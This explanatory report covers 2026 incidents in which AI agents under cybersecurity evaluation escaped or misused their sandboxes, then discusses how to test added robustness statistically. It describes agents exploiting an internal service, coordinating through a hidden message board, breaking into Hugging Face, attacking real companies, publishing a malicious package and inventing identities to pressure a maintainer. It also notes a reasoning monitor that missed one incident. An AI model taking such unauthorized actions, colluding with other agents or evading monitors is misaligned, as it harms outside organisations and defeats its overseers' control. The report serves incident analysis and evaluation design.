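In cybersecurity tests, an agent tries to break into simulated computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that block hacking to measure what the model can do. This leaves the sandbox as the main protection for people outside the test. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in such tests had taken unauthorized actions on real outside systems.

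### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI intended its sandboxes to keep agents off the public internet and apart from one another. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that had its own internet connection and downloaded packages for them. The design depended on agents being unable to use this service for anything else.

In May, agents began using the service to leave notes for one another. They used a credential that OpenAI had given to all of them, so this required no flaw in the software. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents also exploited several flaws in the service, some previously unknown, and reached the internet in May and again from July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

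The test launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Each agent had its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes relied on the same service, so when one agent found a way out, hundreds could soon use it.

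Many of these agents may have had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents' activity crashed the package service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, blocked the known route to that control and removed the shared credential from new runs. The staff leading this response did not know the significance of the earlier messages.

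Testing resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages and had regained internet access. They then exploited a different flaw. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the first message board existed, so clearing the board may not have removed what the model had learned from it.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, after another internal alert. It then removed the package service from the research environment, initially blocked all outgoing connections, and moved agents into stronger sandboxes. It also shut down the research model and plans to monitor agents' reasoning more closely.

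### Anthropic's models and an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The tests used environments built by Irregular, a security testing company. Anthropic believed these environments had no internet access and told the models so, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

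In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

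Irregular's environment caused a similar incident with an OpenAI model. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that the model had broken into a real website whose name matched a fictional target's, again through a connection left open by mistake. Both companies relied on Irregular's environment, so using an outside tester did not give them independent protection.

Anthropic first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it partly withdrew this explanation because it found that the models had dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The misconfiguration that let the models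 reach real systems does not fully explain why they attacked them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, state which systems are in scope and monitor each run as it happens. It also wants prompts to include an instruction not to use the internet, rather than a statement that the model has no access, which may be untrue.

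Anthropic also ran its newer monitors on the records of the incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably, and the checker in auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

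AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its tests therefore did not involve broken isolation. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but no software kept them from misusing the internet. The instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. According to OpenAI, the instructions did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet.

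AISI had assumed that agents would use it only to get tools. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

In its own account, the institute confirms the widely reported figure of 10 runs with unauthorized actions out of 122, or 8 percent. Those 10 runs included 19 such actions. The rate differed greatly between models.

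| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another company's agent had left in public. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often these models would behave this way elsewhere.

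In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on July 28, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and that alert people, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped them. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and its testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation.

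### Misconfiguration or unknown flaws

Press reports differ on how the agents got out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of the environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the incidents to the misunderstanding that left the environment connected. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, also described AISI's case as an escape. Anthropic's account supports Axios' explanation, and AISI's account contradicts Constantin's description.

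| Tests | Intended internet access | How agents reached outside systems | Did they need an unknown flaw in the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | Software packages only, through an internal service | By exploiting that service | Yes, and design choices made the damage worse |
| Anthropic's tests in Irregular's environment | None | Through a connection left open by mistake | No |
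| Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models | None | Through a connection left open by mistake | No |
| AISI's tests | Open access | Through the access they were given | No |

The Hugging Face case had both kinds of cause. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) emphasized a previously unknown flaw and called the environment "highly isolated". Its technical report, published five weeks later, also described the shared credential, the earlier warnings and the varying network rules. The unknown flaw gave agents their main route to the internet, but a flaw in one service could defeat many supposedly separate sandboxes because OpenAI had chosen to connect them all to that service, which had internet access. On July 19, agents also got further into OpenAI's own systems by exploiting a flaw that was already public.

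The two causes need different remedies. A tester can find an open connection before a run by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. The same check would not reveal an unknown flaw, so protecting against such a flaw requires a second barrier that does not depend on the first. A misconfiguration can also go unnoticed for a long time because the tests appear to run normally. The earliest of Anthropic's known incidents happened in January, and the company found none of them until July.

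### What incident reports can show

Incident reports like these cannot show how common a failure is without a count of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong, and even a large count may include runs that aren't comparable. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had attacked real organizations, or about 1 in 23,500. It then discovered that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including ordinary training and tests unrelated to hacking, and still knew of only seven such runs, or about 1 in 69 million. The rate fell because the wider search counted far more transcripts, not because the models had become safer. To estimate how often a model attacks when it has an open internet connection, Anthropic would need to count only the runs that had one.

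It is also unclear what counts as one failure. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could count as 700 failures or as one, since they recruited and helped one another. Calculating a failure rate by dividing 700 by the number of agents launched would assume that each agent decided independently.

Near misses rarely become public. Anthropic's August review found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside the sandbox, but the company did not publish how many. OpenAI described the May and June activity only after the July attack made it important. Neither company was required to report these events, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar ones have happened at other developers, noticed or not.

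Early accounts can also get the causes wrong. OpenAI first wrote that its agents attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR's investigators concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answer but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

Outside investigation helps, but this one was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and focused on July 7 to 13. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

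### Stronger models and old boundaries

A sandbox's record with weaker models does not show that it will hold a stronger one. Suppose a sandbox has flaws that a weak model would find and use to get out once in a million runs, and a stronger model once in a thousand. The weak model has a 99 percent chance of completing 10,000 runs without getting out, while the stronger model would get out about ten times in the same number of runs.

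Giving a model more time or more help can have a similar effect. OpenAI found that agents using a very large amount of reasoning were responsible for most of the Hugging Face incident, and the message board let them build on one another's discoveries. A short test of a single agent would have missed this.

However, even a weaker model can use an open connection. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, several months before Mythos 5 published its package. A stronger model may still do more damage once it is outside the sandbox.

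### Harm that isolation may have prevented

Isolation probably limited the harm in some of these cases. On July 9, network controls blocked one of OpenAI's agents from connecting directly to the internet, so it had to find a route through the package service. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect customer data. Anthropic's tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its customer data or sensitive internal systems, so the open connection did not expose them. In AISI's case, a member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, which contained it.

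Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This is plausible, since the models reached the internet without exploiting any flaw in the boundary. But these runs don't show whether Mythos 5 would have looked for such a flaw if the connection had been closed. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to leave its sandbox.

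AISI's sandbox also kept the agents out of the institute's other systems. That is only weak evidence of its strength, because AISI found no agent that had tried to break through it.

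## What a convincing test of added robustness requires

Incident reports can show that a safeguard failed, but to show that an architecture makes failures rarer, a company has to run systems with and without it on the same tasks and count everything that goes wrong. Each requirement below prevents a mistake that can make such a test misleading.

| Requirement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Compare the system with the best single model at equal cost | Crediting the architecture with a gain that a better model or more computation would also have produced |
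| Test each checker on errors its own generator made | Trusting a checker that catches invented errors but misses the generator's usual ones |
| Publish how often the parts fail together, as well as each part's error rate | Multiplying the separate rates as if the parts failed independently |
| Count false accepts, false rejects and refusals to answer | Calling a system safer when it only does less work |
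| Classify every failure, with and without the architecture | Missing failures that have moved to another component or type of error |
| Remove each layer in turn | Crediting a layer with protection that the model or another layer provides |
| Let attackers adapt to the complete system | Mistaking resistance to old attacks for resistance to new ones |
| Repeat the test after model updates | Applying old error rates to a system that has changed |

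### A fair comparison

Three agents and a checker use several times as much computation as one agent. The single agent should get the same amount, which it could use for longer reasoning or for testing its own patch. The company should also choose the best single model on one set of tasks and compare it with the ensemble on another. Chen chose the best model on the test questions, which favors the single model because part of its lead on those questions is luck. A company that tries many ensembles and reports the best one favors the ensemble in the same way.

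An unchanged system gives different results when it is rerun. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this for coding agents on 45 hard software tasks. Switching the harness, which is the software around a model, including its instructions and tools, changed whether the agent solved a task in 13 percent of cases at the median. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13 percent. A convincing test therefore needs two runs of the company's single agent. If the new architecture changes the results no more than the rerun does, the test has not shown an improvement.

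*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. It also describes positive controls, cases with a known effect that the test should detect. For a checker, these could be patches that the company already knows are bad.

The agent must not be able to look up the answers. Liu and Han discarded their early runs because models from DeepSeek and Qwen had downloaded the published fix in 71 percent of trials with web access. If the tasks are public, removing a sandbox could therefore raise an agent's score by letting it copy published solutions.

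### Finding out where failures go

Developers can estimate how much an ensemble could gain, before building it, by measuring how often all its models fail on the same question. In one of Chen's tests, all 15 models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, a co-failure rate of 3.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 5.4 percent. The best model scored 92.3 percent. If that score is accurate, a method that returns one of the models' answers is unlikely to beat it by more than 5.8 percentage points (100 − 1.9 − 92.3).

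That is an upper limit, and the actual gain can be zero. Chen tried four routers that chose a model for each question. None clearly beat the best single model, and one chose that model every time.

The grading needs checking too. Chen's first grading program misread long-winded answers, which changed one model's score by 26 points and scores by 5 points on average.

Nogueira and colleagues count how many tests generated programs fail in common and compare that with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests and their failures are unrelated, they should share about 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2 failures. Because some tests are harder than others, the researchers calculate this separately for ordinary and unusual inputs. Someone still has to read the failed programs to find the causes.

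A company that uses a chain of checks can also test its estimate of how much the checks overlap. Han suggests making the estimate from a few verdicts per error, using it to predict the accuracy of a longer chain, and then running that chain to test the prediction. In a simulation, predictions based on eight verdicts per error closely matched the true accuracy of chains of up to 25 checks.

### Removing layers and adapting attacks

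Anthropic's prompt-injection test of auto mode shows why it matters to test a system with a layer removed. No attack succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09 percent succeeded without it, or about 2 in 2,160 if that figure covers all three models tested. If auto mode had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance that both successes occurred in the runs without it. The test therefore provides almost no evidence of how much protection auto mode adds for these models.

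Removing one layer at a time can also make useful layers look useless. If the checker and the sandbox would both stop the same deletion, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets the deletion through. Three layers have only eight combinations, counting the one with no layers, so a company can test them all.

The attacks in Anthropic's test had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. The result therefore shows how well those attacks transferred to newer models. An adaptive test would let attackers see which attempts fail and revise them, and would allow the same number of attempts against each version of the system. The main result would be the share of scenarios in which the attackers eventually succeed.

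Updating a model can also require updating the software that runs it. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, used a fixed version of Claude Code, but Claude Opus 5 did not work with that version and had to be tested with a later one. The researchers judged that rerunning every earlier model would be too expensive, but running even one earlier model on both versions would help separate the effect of the new model from that of the new software.

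Results for one model may not hold for another. Liu and Han found that the OpenCode harness had a success rate 8 to 9 percentage points lower than two competing harnesses when used with one Qwen model. With a DeepSeek model and a different set of tasks, its success rate was 14 points higher than that of one of those competitors.

### How many cases a test needs

If a system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n, the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. A company that sees no failures in 300 independent trials can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

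If the 720 unsuccessful attacks on each model in auto mode had been independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4 percent. But they covered only 72 scenarios. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the repeated attempts add little, and the bound for a new scenario is 3/72, or about 4 percent. Testing three models does not add scenarios, because all three faced the same 72. Both bounds hold only if future attacks resemble the ones tested.

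Related test questions cause the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent made the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the score, about a third of its correct size. Coding tasks from the same repository may be related too, so the analysis should group them by repository.

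Small samples give wide confidence intervals even when every case is independent. Anthropic's classifier missed nine of 52 real overeager actions, or 17 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. If an updated classifier missed only five of 52 similar actions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Rare failures require much larger tests. Suppose a company wants to detect a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, with an 80 percent chance of success and the usual 5 percent significance level. If it gives each system different tasks, the number of tasks per system is about

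n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, this is about 4,700 tasks per system.

Giving both systems the same tasks usually reduces this number. Only the tasks that one system completes and the other fails help to show which is better. Miller recommends this paired design because models tend to get the same questions wrong, so pairing removes some of the random variation from the difference between their scores. The table shows how many tasks a company would need to detect the same fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

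| Design | Tasks per system |
|---|---|
| Different tasks for each system | 4,700 |
| Same tasks, but the two systems' failures are unrelated | 4,700 |
| Same tasks, and the new system prevents failures on 0.75 percent of them but causes new ones on 0.25 percent | 3,100 |
| Same tasks, and the new system prevents failures on 0.5 percent of them and causes no new ones | 1,600 |

A checker that reads patches the agent has already written can come close to the last row, because both versions start from the same patches. If the agent writes new patches for each version, random differences between runs create extra disagreements, so the company needs more tasks.

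Many tests of coding agents are too small to detect modest improvements. Liu and Han calculate that, even with paired tasks, a 45-task test detects a difference of 12 percentage points only about half the time. A test with 445 tasks can detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Some systems need failure rates far below anything a test can measure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives the example of a flight system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

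Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs from an earlier experiment to project how their failure rates would fall as testers removed bugs. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Voting does not avoid the problem, because testers still have to establish how often the voters fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two programs fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose the true rate is once in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher. There would still be about a 92 percent chance of seeing no joint failure in a century of testing, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently.

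Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no information about the failure rate, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. The observer could give it an even chance of surviving a million hours after the same test only if they had thought this almost as likely beforehand, so the test would add little to their confidence.

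A good record with similar systems can support such a belief only weakly. If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, that is 90 percent, far too low to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The estimate also assumes that the new system is like the old ones, which is hard to establish for a new language model.

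These arguments do not set one limit for all software. A company can run thousands of coding tasks in parallel, so it could test a claim of one failure in 10,000 tasks by checking that about 30,000 independent tasks produce no failures. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster computers have made very large simulated tests possible. The main doubt may then be about the test software and the program that decides whether each result is right. If that program cannot recognize a certain rounding error, running a million more tasks will not reveal it.

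### What proof and structure can add

A proof can cover every input, including those that no test would reach. For the coding agent, engineers might prove that a small program never lets a write command change a file outside the copied repository. With that proof, they would not need to estimate how often the agent tries to make such a change.

Littlewood and Strigini identify two limits on this kind of evidence. The proof may contain a mistake, though better tools can make this less likely. A harder problem is that the proof is about a formal description of the system, which may not match the system in use. For example, the proof about write commands would not help if someone connected the agent to the live database through another tool.

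The company can estimate how often the proof's assumptions are false and assume that the system fails whenever they are. If 1 in 1,000 installations has a network rule that breaks an assumption, the company cannot use the proof alone to claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 installations are unsafe. Checking the configuration of each installation may then reduce risk more than improving the proof.

Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it. They also recommend keeping the number of interacting parts small and their interactions simple, so that engineers can analyze the system's reliability. This is a reason to be cautious about adding agents and learned checkers, since each one can interact with the others in new ways.

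Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems and designing the surroundings so that no complex program has to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines that never assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant's overall risk must be lower than that, other protection has to provide the further reduction. Backups that the coding agent cannot reach would limit the damage from a deletion even if the model, the checker and the sandbox all failed.

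### A complete study of the coding agent

A company could test the billing agent on 1,000 tasks drawn from many repositories of its own unpublished work. Accountants would work out the correct results from company policy, without using the specification the agents receive, so a mistaken specification would count as a failure. The company would decide beforehand how to weigh a wrong invoice, a deleted record and an unfinished task.

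The study would run all eight combinations of the ensemble, the checker and the sandbox. It would also run the best single model with the full system's budget, then repeat that run to measure random variation. Every version would work inside an outer test environment with invented customer records, so removing the sandbox under test could not harm anyone. Before each run, testers would try to reach the internet and the company's real systems from inside that environment.

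For every task, the study would record each agent's answer, each checker's verdict, any action the sandbox blocked and the final outcome. These records would show how often the parts failed together. The company would also test the checker several times on each bad patch its own agents had written.

The people who approve the final patches are part of the system, so the study could show the checker's verdict to a randomly chosen half of them and hide it from the rest. If reviewers who see "approved" miss more errors than the others, the checker has replaced some of the agent's failures with failures by reviewers.

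The table gives invented results for the main comparison. Each task has one outcome, and if several things go wrong, the worst one counts.

| Outcome in 1,000 tasks | Best single agent, same budget | Full system, if it removes failures | Full system, if it relocates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 940 | 965 | 917 |
| Wrong patch delivered | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| Harmful action | 10 | 1 | 1 |
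| No usable result | 10 | 19 | 67 |
| Total failures | 60 | 35 | 83 |
| Tasks that failed before and now succeed | – | 35 | 14 |
| Tasks that succeeded before and now fail | – | 10 | 37 |

The two versions of the full system would score the same if a study counted only wrong patches and harmful actions. They differ when the study also counts unfinished tasks and compares the systems' results on each task. In the third column, the full system fixes 35 tasks and breaks 10. If the full system had no real effect, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests, assuming the tasks are independent.

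In the last column, total failures rise from 60 to 83, so the architecture has added more failures than it has removed. The company might still want the architecture, but should then describe the result as trading one type of failure for another.

Several other results would count against a claim of added robustness. The improvement might be no larger than the difference between the two runs of the single agent. The ensemble might improve on an average agent but only match the best one. Or removing the checker from every combination might leave the failures unchanged, which would mean the checker had no measurable effect on these tasks.

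Prompt injection must be tested separately, because ordinary tasks contain too few attacks. To support a claim that attackers succeed in fewer than 1 percent of scenarios, the company would need about 300 different scenarios with no successes. The attackers would know how the system works and have a fixed number of attempts at each scenario. They would also attack the single agent, adapting their methods to each system. If they succeeded about equally often against both, the test would have shown no benefit from the added layers against these attackers, even if the layers stopped every attack from an older collection.

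The study could not determine how often the agent would destroy a live database. If no such event occurred in 1,000 tasks, the rate would probably be below 0.3 percent, which could still mean a lost database every few hundred tasks. For that risk, the company would need a structural argument, such as that the agent has no password for the database and no network route to it. It would have to check both facts in the installation it actually uses.

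When the company updates a model, it should repeat the comparison between the full system and the best single agent, adding some new tasks to the old ones. If possible, it should change one component at a time. If it changed the generator, it would also need a new set of bad patches to test the checker on.
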